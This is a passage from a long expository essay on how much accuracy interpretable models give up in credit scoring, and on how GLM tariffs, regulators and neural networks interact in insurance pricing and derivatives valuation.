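Hu and colleagues tested the EBM and GAMI-Net on simulated data where they knew the true formula. With a correlation of 0.5 between inputs, both models missed two of eight real interactions in one test because false pairs that resembled the real ones ranked higher. In another test, the EBM's curves for two inputs turned up slightly where the true effect was flat. They then fitted the models to a million mortgage records. The EBM did not select the interaction between unemployment and credit score, which their own method ranked among the strongest, but it did select several pairs involving a late-delinquency flag that applied to only 0.2% of the records. A validator can catch some of these problems by refitting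 the model on different samples and distrusting any curve that changes shape.

A developer can also keep the model simple by moving the complexity into its inputs. For example, a scorecard might have 12 rows, one of which is a "cash-flow index" that a neural network calculates from two years of bank transactions. The scorecard meets every restriction on Sudjianto and Zhang's list, but nobody can say why an applicant's index is low. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore add that the inputs must themselves have a real meaning. The inputs in one of the data sets that Lumadjeng and colleagues used don't, because they are anonymised mixtures of the original card-payment records. A reader learns nothing about the payment from them, even when a rule has only three conditions.

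Some calculated inputs are acceptable. The debt ratio combines two numbers, and people understand it better than either. An applicant who disputes the ratio can point to the wrong income figure, and the lender can correct it and recalculate. With the cash-flow index, however, an applicant could dispute a transaction but would have no way to know whether it had made any difference. A bank that uses such an index has to validate and explain the network that produces it, just as it would if the network made the decision.

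## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

The argument for explicitly parameterised models also assumes that a firm loses little accuracy by using one. People often test this by asking whether "machine learning" beats logistic regression, which conflates whether tree ensembles beat scorecards with whether neural networks beat tree ensembles. If tree ensembles beat scorecards but neural networks do no better than tree ensembles, a lender that cannot use a neural network loses no accuracy as long as it can still use trees.

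### The evidence up to 2021

The usual starting point is a 2015 benchmark in which Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classification methods on eight retail credit datasets. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) reports that methods that combine many models, including random forests, ranked borrowers better than traditional techniques. Kanziga and colleagues put the gain at 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

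Deep networks then transformed image recognition and language processing, but made little difference to predictions from tabular credit data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Gunnarsson and colleagues, who thought deep learning could help default prediction mainly by making other kinds of data, such as text, usable. Other work from 2021 is consistent with this view. *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, by Alonso and Carbó (2021), the economists who estimated the capital savings, also found that tree ensembles did best. *Look Who's Talking* (2021) used the 2016 accounts of small and medium-sized Italian firms to predict defaults in 2017, and found that XGBoost classified the defaulters better than three interpretable models and a neural network.

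In a public contest in 2018, FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, released about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit lines secured on a home and challenged researchers to explain their predictions. A Duke University team that included Rudin entered a two-layer additive model instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. The first layer turns each group of related inputs, such as those about late payments, into a small risk score, and the second combines these scores into an overall estimate. The team reported that the model was as accurate as neural networks, but small differences are hard to detect in a data set of this size. With 2,000 test applicants, half of them bad risks, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the contest could easily have missed a neural network's lead of 0.005.

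### From the scorecard to the tree ensemble

In the widest recent comparison, Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 sets of data on defaults, two of them private. They split each set into fifths and tested every method on each fifth after training it on the other four. All the methods used the same prepared data, and those with settings to tune got 20 tuning attempts each. On average, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.715 and CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting, reached 0.750.

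The difference of 0.035 probably overstates what a careful scorecard developer would lose. The regression used no bins, so it could not fit curved relations as a scorecard can. Results also depend heavily on software and tuning. XGBoost averaged only 0.725 and LightGBM 0.747, although both use gradient boosting, as CatBoost does. When the researchers compared the best method of each type, a standard test found no statistically significant difference between CatBoost and logistic regression, though a test on 14 data sets has little power.

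Binning does not always close the gap between logistic regression and more complex models. Kanziga and colleagues tested a logistic regression with weight-of-evidence bins on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders. It scored 0.719, against 0.775 for XGBoost. Pratama and Tseng found a larger difference on 32,581 loans, where an unbinned logistic regression scored 0.866 and a random forest scored 0.940. However, their inputs included the grade and interest rate that the original lender had already given each loan, which a lender assessing a new application would not have yet.

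Schwartz and colleagues came closer to a lender's real situation by testing their models on later loans. They trained on Lending Club loans made up to July 2015 and tested on those made from August 2015 to December 2018. Logistic regression scored 0.665 and XGBoost 0.669, a difference of 0.003 before rounding. They did not tune these models extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might have scored higher.

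| Study | Logistic regression | Best tree ensemble | Best ordinary network | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baesens and colleagues, 14 data sets | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.749 | Random fifths |
| Pratama and Tseng, 32,581 loans | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.931 | Random fifth |
| Kanziga and colleagues, 30,000 card holders | 0.719 | 0.775 | – | Same period |
| Schwartz and colleagues, Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.669 | – | Later loans |

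Tree ensembles therefore have a higher AUC than logistic regression on most data sets, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to 0.07. The smallest gap comes from the only test on loans made after those in the training data. This may be because flexible models can learn patterns that weaken when the economy or the lender's customers change, which a random split would not reveal. But Lending Club's borrowers may also be hard for any method to tell apart, and one data set is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

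### How much of the gap an interpretable model can close

A lender that wants more accuracy than a scorecard offers can try an additive model before an unconstrained tree ensemble. In the same Lending Club test, an Explainable Boosting Machine, which is an additive model, scored 0.674, slightly ahead of XGBoost. Better tuning might have reversed their order, but the additive model clearly lost little accuracy. It still scored 0.672 with only 20 inputs. Penalised logistic tree regression did worse than both models. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods but no additive model, so there is less evidence on additive models than on trees or networks.

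Koklev measured how much accuracy models lose under monotonic constraints. He trained three boosting programs with and without the constraints on five public data sets, using the same inputs, test borrowers and choice of settings in each comparison.

| Data set | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Average loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
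| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

The losses are percentages of the AUC itself, so a 1.1% loss from 0.775 is less than 0.01. On the Taiwanese data, Kanziga and colleagues found an AUC gap of 0.056 between their binned regression and XGBoost. A lender using constrained trees would therefore probably keep most of the advantage over a scorecard, though the two studies split the data differently. For Lending Club, the test loans again came from a later period (2017 and 2018) than the training loans (2007 to 2015).

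The Polish result shows the risk of relying on AUC alone. Fewer than one firm in twenty went bankrupt. The constraints lowered by about 15% a measure of how well the model picks out those firms, and raised the error in its predicted probabilities by 13%. Koklev had constrained nearly two-thirds of the inputs, and some of the expected directions may not have held for these firms.

A constraint can also change who gets a loan while barely affecting the AUC. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco and colleagues, 2025) examines this question by comparing XGBoost on Lending Club data with and without monotonic constraints. Suppose two models each approve 80,000 of 100,000 applicants but agree on only 77,000 of them. Switching from one to the other gives credit to 3,000 people and denies it to another 3,000. The people affected probably have unusual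 combinations of characteristics, because a constraint changes an estimate most where data is sparse, as it did for the 20 people with low debt ratios in the earlier example.

The hybrid scorecard of Kanziga and colleagues matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, with an AUC of 0.776. But by their own measure, the trees' correction drove the estimate for 65% of the card holders, and only 6% had a fully interpretable score. That measure has flaws, but it suggests that the hybrid gained its accuracy by giving up interpretable scores for most card holders. On the East African survey data, where the models predicted who had a bank account rather than who would default, the hybrid scored 0.869, against 0.854 for logistic regression and 0.873 for XGBoost.

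A lender can also simplify too far. Lumadjeng and colleagues found that turning inputs into yes-or-no conditions lowered average precision from 0.377 to 0.303 on a set of 30,000 card accounts. Counting the conditions without assigning them points gave 0.334.

### From the tree ensemble to the neural network

On ordinary credit tables, with one row per borrower and a few dozen columns, there is no sign that a neural network trained by the lender does better than a tree ensemble. Baesens and colleagues tested 15 types of network, several of them designed for tables. The best averaged 0.7493, against 0.7496 for CatBoost, and a plain multilayer network scored 0.740. Comparing CatBoost with the best network favors the networks, because the researchers could identify the best of the 15 only after seeing the results.

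Pratama and Tseng's best network scored 0.931, lower than both the random forest and XGBoost. Their most accurate model scored 0.954, but it combined a network with four boosted-tree models, so its gain of 0.014 over the random forest did not come from the network alone.

The pattern is similar for loss given default. On seven data sets, linear regression explained an average of 34% of the variation in losses, compared with 45% for the best ordinary neural network and 49% for CatBoost.

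Pratama and Tseng offer a plausible reason why trees suit credit data better than networks do. Trees split each input at thresholds, and credit risk may jump between one loan grade and the next or once debt payments pass a certain share of income. Networks are better suited to smooth relationships and to raw data such as image pixels, whereas credit data has already been organized into meaningful columns.

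A lender that avoids ordinary networks because they are hard to explain therefore gives up no measurable accuracy on this kind of data. This weakens the complaint that the rules keep lenders from using better models, at least for networks. The complaint is stronger where the rules discourage tree ensembles.

### Pretrained models for tables

The newest networks, called tabular foundation models, are a partial exception. Their developers have already trained them on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial. The lender supplies a table of past borrowers with known outcomes, together with the new applicants, and the network estimates the applicants' risk in one pass, with no change to its weights. A language model works in a similar way when it learns a task from a few examples in the prompt.

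One of these models, TabPFN-3, had the highest average AUC in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, at 0.764. It beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets and CatBoost on 13, even though CatBoost was tuned for each set and TabPFN-3 was not. Its average lead over CatBoost was 0.015. The researchers estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 was better by more than 0.01 and a 43% probability that the two were practically equivalent. Another of these models, the original TabPFN, scored only 0.703, below logistic regression.

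The researchers then shrank some of the larger data sets, and separately removed defaults from them, to see where pretraining helps most:

| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With 30,000 borrowers, the pretrained model's lead over CatBoost shrank to 0.009. CatBoost won on only one full data set, which had more than 300,000 borrowers. Pretraining therefore seems most useful for a new product or a portfolio with few defaults, which is also where a complex model is hardest to check. However, the test created scarce defaults by removing most of them from a large portfolio, which may not behave like one where defaults are naturally rare.

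TabPFN-3 was also worse at estimating the overall level of risk. It predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. This error matters for setting interest rates but hardly for ranking applicants, and the lender can correct the probabilities in a simple separate step, which also works for scorecards. In the East African study, rescaling the logistic regression's probabilities removed most of the error that the hybrid appeared to have fixed.

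The benchmark split its data at random, so it cannot show whether the lead would last on later borrowers. The estimates are also harder to explain than those of a network the lender trained itself, because each depends both on weights that someone else trained on other tables and on the past borrowers the lender supplied. The reasons for refusing an applicant might change if the lender swapped some of those borrowers for others. Baesens and colleagues call for research on whether explanations stay stable after such swaps, and whether they reflect the lender's own evidence or patterns learned in pretraining.

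### Transactions, text and very large samples

Networks have a clearer advantage when the original data are not in a table. A current account may record thousands of payments, each with a date, an amount and a merchant. Someone has to summarise these payments, for example as average monthly income, before a tree ensemble can use them, whereas a network can process them in order and learn its own summary.

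The Brazilian digital bank Nubank built such a network to predict credit default. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that it improved test AUC by 1.25% over a LightGBM baseline. This was three times the gain from a typical new model that leads to a significant business result, and Nubank later deployed its models to more than 100 million users. In fraud detection, *FraudTransformer* (2025) describes a network that reads sequences of events at HSBC. The network beat logistic regression, XGBoost and LightGBM, both at ranking payments and at picking out the rare frauds.

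These results do not separate the benefit of the network from the benefit of the data, because HSBC's network used the sequence and timing of events while the other methods used prepared features. A fairer test would give the trees the best features a skilled analyst could write to summarize the same history. Some of the network's advantage might disappear, and a lender could then use those features in an additive model. But writing hundreds of features takes time, and the analyst has to guess in advance which patterns matter.

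Other firms have trained networks on even larger collections of payments. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a family of models that the financial technology company Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customers and adapted to several tasks, including credit scoring. Visa trained a network on six billion card transactions. Larger models may not predict much better. When Revolut's models predicted whether a subscription payment would recur, the improvement was modest and nearly the same for the smallest model as for one a hundred times larger, though this task is much simpler than predicting default.

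Baesens and colleagues also say deep learning gets excellent results on text and on data about the links between borrowers. For example, a lender might use a neural network to analyze a loan officer's notes on a small business. To show that this helps, the lender would have to compare its usual model with and without the notes, because the notes may only repeat what is already in the accounts.

Much less evidence supports the idea that networks overtake trees on ordinary tabular data once the data set is large enough. The pretrained models' lead shrank as the number of borrowers grew. The public data sets are much smaller than a national lender's records of millions of past loans, though, so such a lender might still find that networks do better.

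### What a difference in AUC is worth

Pratama and Tseng give a rare published example of what a higher AUC means for decisions. Of 6,517 test loans, 1,422 defaulted. Their combined model missed 364 of these and wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers. The random forest missed 370 and flagged 44. If a missed default costs ten times as much as a wrongly refused customer, the combined model's total cost is $40+10\times364=3{,}680$ units, against 3,744 for the random forest. At that cost ratio, the AUC gain of 0.014 reduced the total cost by only 1.7%.

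The same calculation gives 5,300 units for logistic regression, 42% more than for the random forest. It gives 4,090 for the best network and 4,122 for XGBoost, although XGBoost had the higher AUC. The two rankings can differ because AUC averages over all cut-offs, while a lender uses only one. None of the cut-offs was chosen with these costs in mind, and Pratama and Tseng conclude that choosing the cut-off well would help a lender more than searching for a better model.

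Small percentages still add up at a large lender. Suppose a lender receives a million applications a year, 5% of the applicants would default if approved, and it approves the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of the same width, with the defaulters' curve centred $d$ standard deviations higher. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad 0.95\,\Phi(t)+0.05\,\Phi(t-d)=0.80,$$

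where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $t$ is the cut-off. The first equation gives $d$, the second gives $t$, and the lender approves $50{,}000\times\Phi(t-d)$ people who go on to default. The table applies this to the average AUCs that Baesens and colleagues found, with a loss of $5,000 for each default:

| Method | AUC | Approved applicants who default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
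| Logistic regression | 0.7147 | 26,800 | $134 million |
| Best ordinary network | 0.7493 | 24,050 | $120 million |
| CatBoost | 0.7496 | 24,030 | $120 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.7644 | 22,800 | $114 million |

Replacing the regression with CatBoost would save this lender about $14 million a year, and the pretrained network would save a further $6 million, not counting any savings in capital. The difference between CatBoost and the best ordinary network would be about $100,000. The AUCs are averages over unrelated data sets, so a real lender's figures could be quite different.

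An improvement from 0.75 to 0.76 would avoid about 830 defaults and save roughly $4 million. The lender could instead keep the number of defaults the same and approve about 11,000 more people. For a lender with 10,000 applications a year, the same improvement would avoid eight defaults and save about $41,000. If the more complex model costs an extra $500,000 a year to validate and monitor, as in the earlier example, it pays for itself only above roughly 120,000 applications a year.

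## Insurance pricing and derivatives valuation

Insurers and trading desks used explicit formulas long before neural networks were available. In both fields, developers have mostly had to design neural networks around the existing formulas, though regulation is a much bigger reason for this in insurance.

### A tariff made of factors

A generalised linear model (GLM) with a logarithmic link gives an insurer a tariff that a customer could check on a pocket calculator. Suppose a year's car insurance has a base premium of $500 and the insurer has fitted three coefficients:

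| Factor | Coefficient | Multiplier | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver under 25 | 0.470 | 1.60 | $800 |
| Lives in a busy district | 0.182 | 1.20 | $960 |
| Five years without a claim | −0.223 | 0.80 | $768 |

In *Random Forest Models*, a presentation to US state regulators, Kloese (2021) pointed out that an insurer can keep all such multipliers in lookup tables, which makes its premiums easy to audit.

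Each factor changes the premium by the same percentage for every driver, but the dollar amount depends on the driver's other factors. Living in a busy district adds 20% to everyone's premium, which is $128 for this driver and $80 for an older one with the same clean record. An insurer explaining a premium should therefore quote the percentages.

Actuaries also like the way the totals behave. Let $y_i$ be the number of claims customer $i$ made, $\mu_i$ the number the model expects, and $x_{ij}=1$ if the customer is under 25. Fitting a Poisson GLM with a log link by maximum likelihood gives

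$$\sum_i (y_i-\mu_i)\,x_{ij}=0,$$

so the expected claims of young drivers in the data add up to exactly the number they made. The same holds for every other group that has its own coefficient. Developers usually stop training a network early to avoid overfitting, and its totals then need not match, even for the whole portfolio.

### Filing a tariff with a US state

US states require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, told a National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) task force that charging two customers with the same risk profile different rates for the same coverage is unfair discrimination under the statutes.

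To use a new tariff, an insurer files it with the state, usually through a shared electronic system. Some states must respond within a limited time, often 30 days, according to a draft manual by the NAIC (2025). With a generalized linear model (GLM), the regulator can pick out a single number, such as a multiplier of 1.20 for busy districts, ask for the claims data behind it, and object to that number alone.

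The association's guidance was written around GLMs, so it later added appendices for other methods. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) covers random forests and gradient boosting in car and home insurance. These are some of the items it lists as necessary to begin a review:

| What the regulator should obtain | Guidance on the answer |
|---|---|
| Why this type of model is appropriate | The reasons should fit the line of business |
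| Number of trees | Fewer is better if the error is about as low |
| Maximum depth of a tree | Eight or more is extremely high |
| Learning rate, for boosted trees | 0.20 or less is common |
| At least one plot for every variable | A rational explanation should come with it |
| Documentation that can reproduce any rate | Every tree, equivalent if-else rules, or a table of every combination of characteristics |

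Not every item is required for every filing, and state law determines what is compulsory. The NAIC doesn't expect an insurer to prove that a variable causes claims, but it suggests closer scrutiny where nobody can offer a rational explanation for the link. NAMIC, a trade body for mutual insurers, had objected to an earlier draft of the main guidance on this point. It argued in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that regulators had no legal basis for requiring factors to be causal or intuitive.

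Documentation is the hardest item to provide for a large ensemble. Kloese's example of a forest is easy to follow because it has only two trees. For a 22-year-old with no claims and a five-year-old car worth $15,000, one tree predicts $10 and the other $15, so the forest predicts the average, $12.50. But a tree of depth eight can have 256 end points, so 1,000 such trees could contain 256,000 rules. Kloese thought a full audit of a forest would probably need a lot of programming.

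A table of every combination would also be hard for a regulator to review, because ten characteristics with ten levels each make ten billion rows. A GLM on the same characteristics covers as many combinations, but the regulator needs only 100 multipliers, because each characteristic has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

In a July 2025 letter reproduced with the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), the insurance trade body APCIA questioned how much regulators would learn from the information requested in draft checklists for newer models. It said that no tree in a new ensemble corresponds to a particular tree in the old one, so an insurer can't compare "current" and "proposed" factors. It thought the "factors" of a neural network might mean even less to a regulator, and asked how the NAIC intended to use them. APCIA's objection to the format is fair, but it is also an admission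 that the ordinary way of reviewing a tariff does not work for these models, which leaves regulators to rely on plots, sample calculations and tests of the results.

States can ask the NAIC's staff for a technical review of a model, but the staff do not approve or endorse models. The chair of the task force stressed this after a consulting firm suggested otherwise, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2026). Two states can read the same review and reach opposite decisions. An insurer with an unusual model therefore has to persuade each state separately, which is a reason to file a kind of model that all of them already understand.

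Neural networks do enter US tariffs, but indirectly. Kloese found that insurers used them mostly to turn images into scores. For example, a home insurer might have a network rate the condition of a roof from an aerial photograph, then assign a multiplier to each rating. The tariff stays readable, although nobody can say exactly why a particular roof received its rating. The NAIC wants regulators to review such a sub-model in the same way as the main model.

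### What international and European supervisors recommend

In its July 2025 *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence*, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) recommends that supervisors require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully. It suggests that an insurer could use only simple, explainable systems, limit complex systems to challenging and fine-tuning more traditional mathematical models, or use a complex system with a tool such as SHAP or LIME and document the tool's limits. Where the risk is high or the tools are weak, the IAIS suggests considering a simpler model.

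The IAIS has a financial reason, as well as a consumer one, for wanting insurers to understand their models. An insurer that misunderstands its model and underprices a group of customers may attract many of them and collect too little to pay their claims. A lender that misjudges a group has much the same problem, but an insurer may face it sooner because customers compare quotes and those who are underpriced have a strong incentive to accept.

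In one of the paper's examples, the customer receives an explanation that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The explanation omits whether each factor raised or lowered the premium. The customer could see both the direction and the size of each effect in the three-factor tariff above.

The European insurance authority, EIOPA, followed in August 2025 with its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, which interprets existing insurance law for national supervisors. The opinion covers car and home insurance but leaves out uses that the AI Act bans or treats as high-risk, such as pricing life and health insurance. It offers the same three options as the IAIS.

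EIOPA accepts that some AI systems cannot be fully explained, and lets insurers compensate with measures such as closer human oversight. But it allows this only where there is no suitable alternative, and its examples are systems that process images, video or text. A car insurer would struggle to justify a neural network that sets premiums on this basis, since a generalised linear model (GLM) is an obvious alternative. EIOPA's illustrative list of records for higher-risk uses includes the reasons for choosing one type of algorithm over others, so an insurer that followed it would have to explain in writing why it chose the network over the GLM.

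EIOPA states that the opinion creates no new requirements, but the industry body Insurance Europe warned that the draft's frequent use of "should" might lead people to read expectations as obligations. The European actuaries' association, AAE (2025), supported EIOPA's approach and pointed to the profession's long experience of governing models.

### Networks built around the tariff

Actuarial researchers have looked for ways to use a network without giving up the GLM. Wüthrich and Merz proposed the combined actuarial neural network in a 2019 editorial called *Yes, we CANN!* It adds a network $N(x)$ to the linear formula:

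$$\ln\mu(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p+N(x).$$

The developer fits the GLM first and sets the network's output weights to zero, so training starts from the existing tariff. The network then learns only effects missing from the tariff. If $N(x)=0.05$ for the young driver above, the premium rises from $768 to about $807.

As with a hybrid scorecard, the insurer can cap the correction, but the tariff has no row for the extra $39. The readable part can also lose its meaning if the developer lets the GLM's coefficients change during training, because the network may account for some of the effect of age and leave the age coefficient too small. Holding the coefficients fixed avoids this.

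Richman and Wüthrich took another route in *LocalGLMnet* (2023). Their model looks like a GLM, but a network calculates the coefficients afresh for each customer:

$$\ln\mu(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1(x)\,x_1+\dots+\beta_p(x)\,x_p.$$

If $\beta_1(x)$ is nearly the same for everyone, the actuary can replace it with a constant. If it is close to zero for everyone, the actuary can drop the input it multiplies. If it varies with another input, the two inputs interact.

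These coefficients are easy to misread because, unlike a GLM's, they do not measure the effect of changing an input. If the network learns $\beta_1(x)=x_1$, the term $\beta_1(x)x_1$ equals $x_1^2$, which changes with $x_1$ at a rate of $2x_1$, twice the coefficient. A term can also depend on a different input from the one in its label. If $\beta_1(x)=x_2/x_1$, the term labelled with the first input equals $x_2$. A regulator would need more than a list of coefficients to rule this out.

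A third approach keeps the network out of the tariff. In *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts compared GLMs, boosted trees and networks on four insurance data sets, then translated what the networks learned into GLMs that an insurer could print as a tariff table. In the running example, a network might predict that young drivers in busy districts make 2.3 times as many claims as the base group, when the tariff implies only $1.60\times1.20=1.92$. The actuary checks this against the claims, adds a factor of about 1.20 for the combination, and refits the GLM, so a regulator can inspect the new factor like any other.

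This is what the IAIS and EIOPA mean by using a complex system to refine a traditional one, and it suits rate filing best of the three. It loses any accuracy that comes from patterns too intricate to write down. The additive network of Laub and colleagues keeps more of that accuracy, since each input has a curve that the regulator can plot, but the insurer would be filing a type of model that few reviewers have seen.

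### Regulation or actuarial custom?

Regulation cannot fully explain why insurers still price with GLMs. Since the 1990s, EU law has generally barred governments from requiring advance approval of insurers' premium scales, so European insurers do not face American-style rate filings. Yet EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) reports that European insurers mostly use simpler and more explainable algorithms, even though half of the non-life insurers in its 2024 survey already used AI. This finding also covers claims handling and fraud, so it is only rough evidence about pricing.

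Actuaries learned to limit the number of factors in their models long before supervisors wrote about AI, because a model that divides customers into small groups will often fit chance variation in claims. Suppose one group of drivers makes 8 claims per 100 drivers a year and another makes 10. With $n$ drivers in each group, the difference in claim rates has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.18/n}$, so each group needs 1,800 drivers for the true difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors.

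The custom of pricing with GLMs is also weaker than it was. In The Actuary Magazine's *Prize-Winning Paper Tackles Machine Learning Actuarial Models*, the researcher Côté describes gradient boosting as the preferred machine-learning method for predicting claims at many Canadian insurers. This does not show that GLMs are no longer the standard for tariffs, because an insurer can use gradient-boosting predictions without building the model into its tariff.

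Insurers probably adopted the generalized linear model (GLM) because of professional practice, and they kept it partly because a table of multipliers is easy to store and sell. In the United States, rate filing now makes the GLM expensive to replace. Even if a neural network performed better, answering months of questions from dozens of regulators could cost an insurer more than the network would earn.

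### Option prices from five parameters

To value a contract that has no quoted price, a trading desk usually picks a formula for how the market moves, adjusts its parameters until it reproduces the prices of traded options, and then applies it to the contract.

A common choice is the model that Steven Heston published in 1993. The share price $S$ has a variance $v$ that itself moves at random:

$$dS=rS\,dt+\sqrt{v}\,S\,dW_1,\qquad dv=\kappa(\bar v-v)\,dt+\xi\sqrt{v}\,dW_2.$$

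Here $r$ is the interest rate, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are random motions with correlation $\rho$. The desk has five numbers to find: today's variance $v_0$, its long-run level $\bar v$, the speed $\kappa$ at which it returns there, its own volatility $\xi$, and $\rho$. It chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\big(C_{\text{model}}(K_i,T_i)-C_{\text{market}}(K_i,T_i)\big)^2,$$

where $C$ is the price of an option with strike price $K_i$ and expiry $T_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to it.

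Each parameter implies something about the market that a validator can dispute. With $v_0=0.04$, $\bar v=0.09$ and $\kappa=2$, expected variance in six months is $0.09-0.05e^{-1}\approx0.072$, so volatility would rise from 20% to about 27%. A trader can judge whether that is plausible. A validator could also object if the fit to a share index gave a positive $\rho$, because volatility in the model would then tend to rise with the market, when it normally jumps as prices fall.

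The validator can also use theory to test the model without past data. If the validator sets $\xi=0$ and $v_0=\bar v$, the prices must match the Black–Scholes formula, which assumes constant volatility. A call option must never gain value as its strike price rises. For three equally spaced strikes, the price of the middle call must not exceed the average of the other two, because otherwise a trader could be paid to take a position that can never lose.

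Heston's model is imperfect, but a validator can see its failings and say which contracts they affect. The model often fits options close to expiry badly, and trading desks refit its parameters daily even though the theory treats four of the five as constants.

### A network that copies a known model

Some pricing models are slow to calculate, and a bank may need millions of prices overnight. The bank can train a neural network in advance by running the slow model on many combinations of inputs and training the network on the results. It then uses the network in place of the model. In *Deeply Learning Derivatives* (2018), Ferguson and Green, then at Scotiabank, did this for an option on a basket of shares and reported valuations a million times faster than traditional models. In *Differential Machine Learning* (2020), Huge and Savine of Danske Bank trained networks on both simulated payoffs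 and how those payoffs respond to market moves, which helps the network learn the sensitivities that traders use to hedge. The papers show that bank staff developed these methods, but not how widely the banks used them in their business.

The network's opacity matters much less here than in lending, because validators can check its prices against those of the slower original model. A validator can draw 100,000 new sets of inputs and price each one with both models. If no error exceeds the bank's tolerance, the validator can be 95% confident that the true share of excessive errors is below about 3 in 100,000, for inputs drawn in the same way. Inputs may fall outside the tested range in a market crash, so the bank needs a rule that sends such cases back to the original model. Nobody has to explain the network's weights, and validators can review the financial assumptions as before, because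 they are those of the original model.

Even small pricing errors can create arbitrage. For one-year calls on a $100 share with 20% volatility and no interest, the Black–Scholes prices at strikes of $99, $100 and $101 are $8.436, $7.966 and $7.515. Buying one call at each outer strike and selling two at the middle strike costs about 2 cents, and the payoff at expiry is never negative. If a neural network overprices the middle call by just 1.5 cents, a trader dealing at the bank's prices would instead receive about 1 cent for taking a position that cannot lose money. An average error of about a cent would look excellent in a report, so validators have to test the relations between prices as well as the prices themselves.

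### Polynomials as an alternative

A bank that only wants a fast copy of a known model may not need a network. Gaß, Glau and colleagues made the case for polynomials in *Chebyshev interpolation for parametric option pricing* (2018). The approximation is

$$p_N(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{N}c_k\,T_k(x),\qquad T_k(x)=\cos(k\arccos x),$$

with the input rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The bank runs the slow model at $N+1$ prescribed points, and those prices determine every $c_k$.

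For the $100-strike call above, five points are enough for the polynomial to approximate the option's price closely at share prices from $80 to $120. The bank would calculate the exact option price at share prices of $80, $85.86, $100, $114.14 and $120. At $110, which is not one of those points, the polynomial gives $14.28 and the exact price is $14.29.

If the pricing function $f$ is smooth enough, the error also has a guaranteed limit:

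$$|f(x)-p_N(x)|\le\frac{4M\varrho^{-N}}{\varrho-1},\qquad \varrho>1.$$

$M$ and $\varrho$ depend on how the function behaves just outside the real interval, and each extra point divides the bound by $\varrho$. A network has no comparably simple bound. Two teams that use the same points will also get the same polynomial, whereas two training runs of a network usually give different weights.

The method scales poorly with the number of inputs. Eleven points for each of five inputs require 161,051 runs of the slow model, and ten inputs require about 26 billion. Some techniques fill in most of the grid from a sample. Zeron and Ruiz used them in *Tensoring Volatility Calibration* (2020) on a model that other researchers had approximated with networks, and reported similar accuracy with 5 to 100 times less effort to build the approximation. The method also converges slowly where the price has a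 kink, as an option's price does at the strike just before expiry. When there are few inputs and the price is smooth, though, the polynomial seems the better choice, and a bank that prefers a network should be able to explain why.

### A network that learns the hedge

Deep hedging removes the reference model. Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Hedging*, had a network decide how much of each hedging instrument to hold at each date. If the bank has sold an option that will pay out $Z$, training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise

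$$R\Big(-Z+\sum_k\delta_k^{\theta}\,(S_{k+1}-S_k)-\text{trading costs}\Big),$$

where $\delta_k^{\theta}$ is the holding the network chooses at date $k$ and $R$ measures the risk of the final profit or loss. The attraction is that the network can allow for trading costs and limits, which the classical formulas leave out. The price follows from the hedge: it is the amount the bank must charge to be no worse off for having sold the option.

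There is no longer a correct answer to check the network against, because the best strategy depends on the objective the bank chose. Suppose one strategy loses $1 on average and $4 on average in its worst 5% of outcomes, while another loses $0.50 on average and $6 on average in its worst 5%. A network trained to minimise the average loss in the worst 5% would correctly choose the first strategy, and one trained to minimise the overall average loss would correctly choose the second.

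Trends in the training data can also distort what the network learns. If simulated share prices rise by 5% a year on average, the network may learn to speculate by holding more shares than the hedge requires, because this improves its results. Buehler and other colleagues later worked on removing such trends from the simulations, but someone has to notice a trend before it can be removed.

Validators can still test the network by training it in a simulated market without trading costs, where theory gives the best hedge, and checking that it finds that hedge. The 2019 paper included such a test with Heston's model. Validators can also run the network on past market data and compare its results with those of the desk's usual hedge. A desk sees its profit and loss every day, so it learns of ordinary mistakes far sooner than a lender does. These checks are less reliable for rare crashes, because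 the network may have seen none like the next one.

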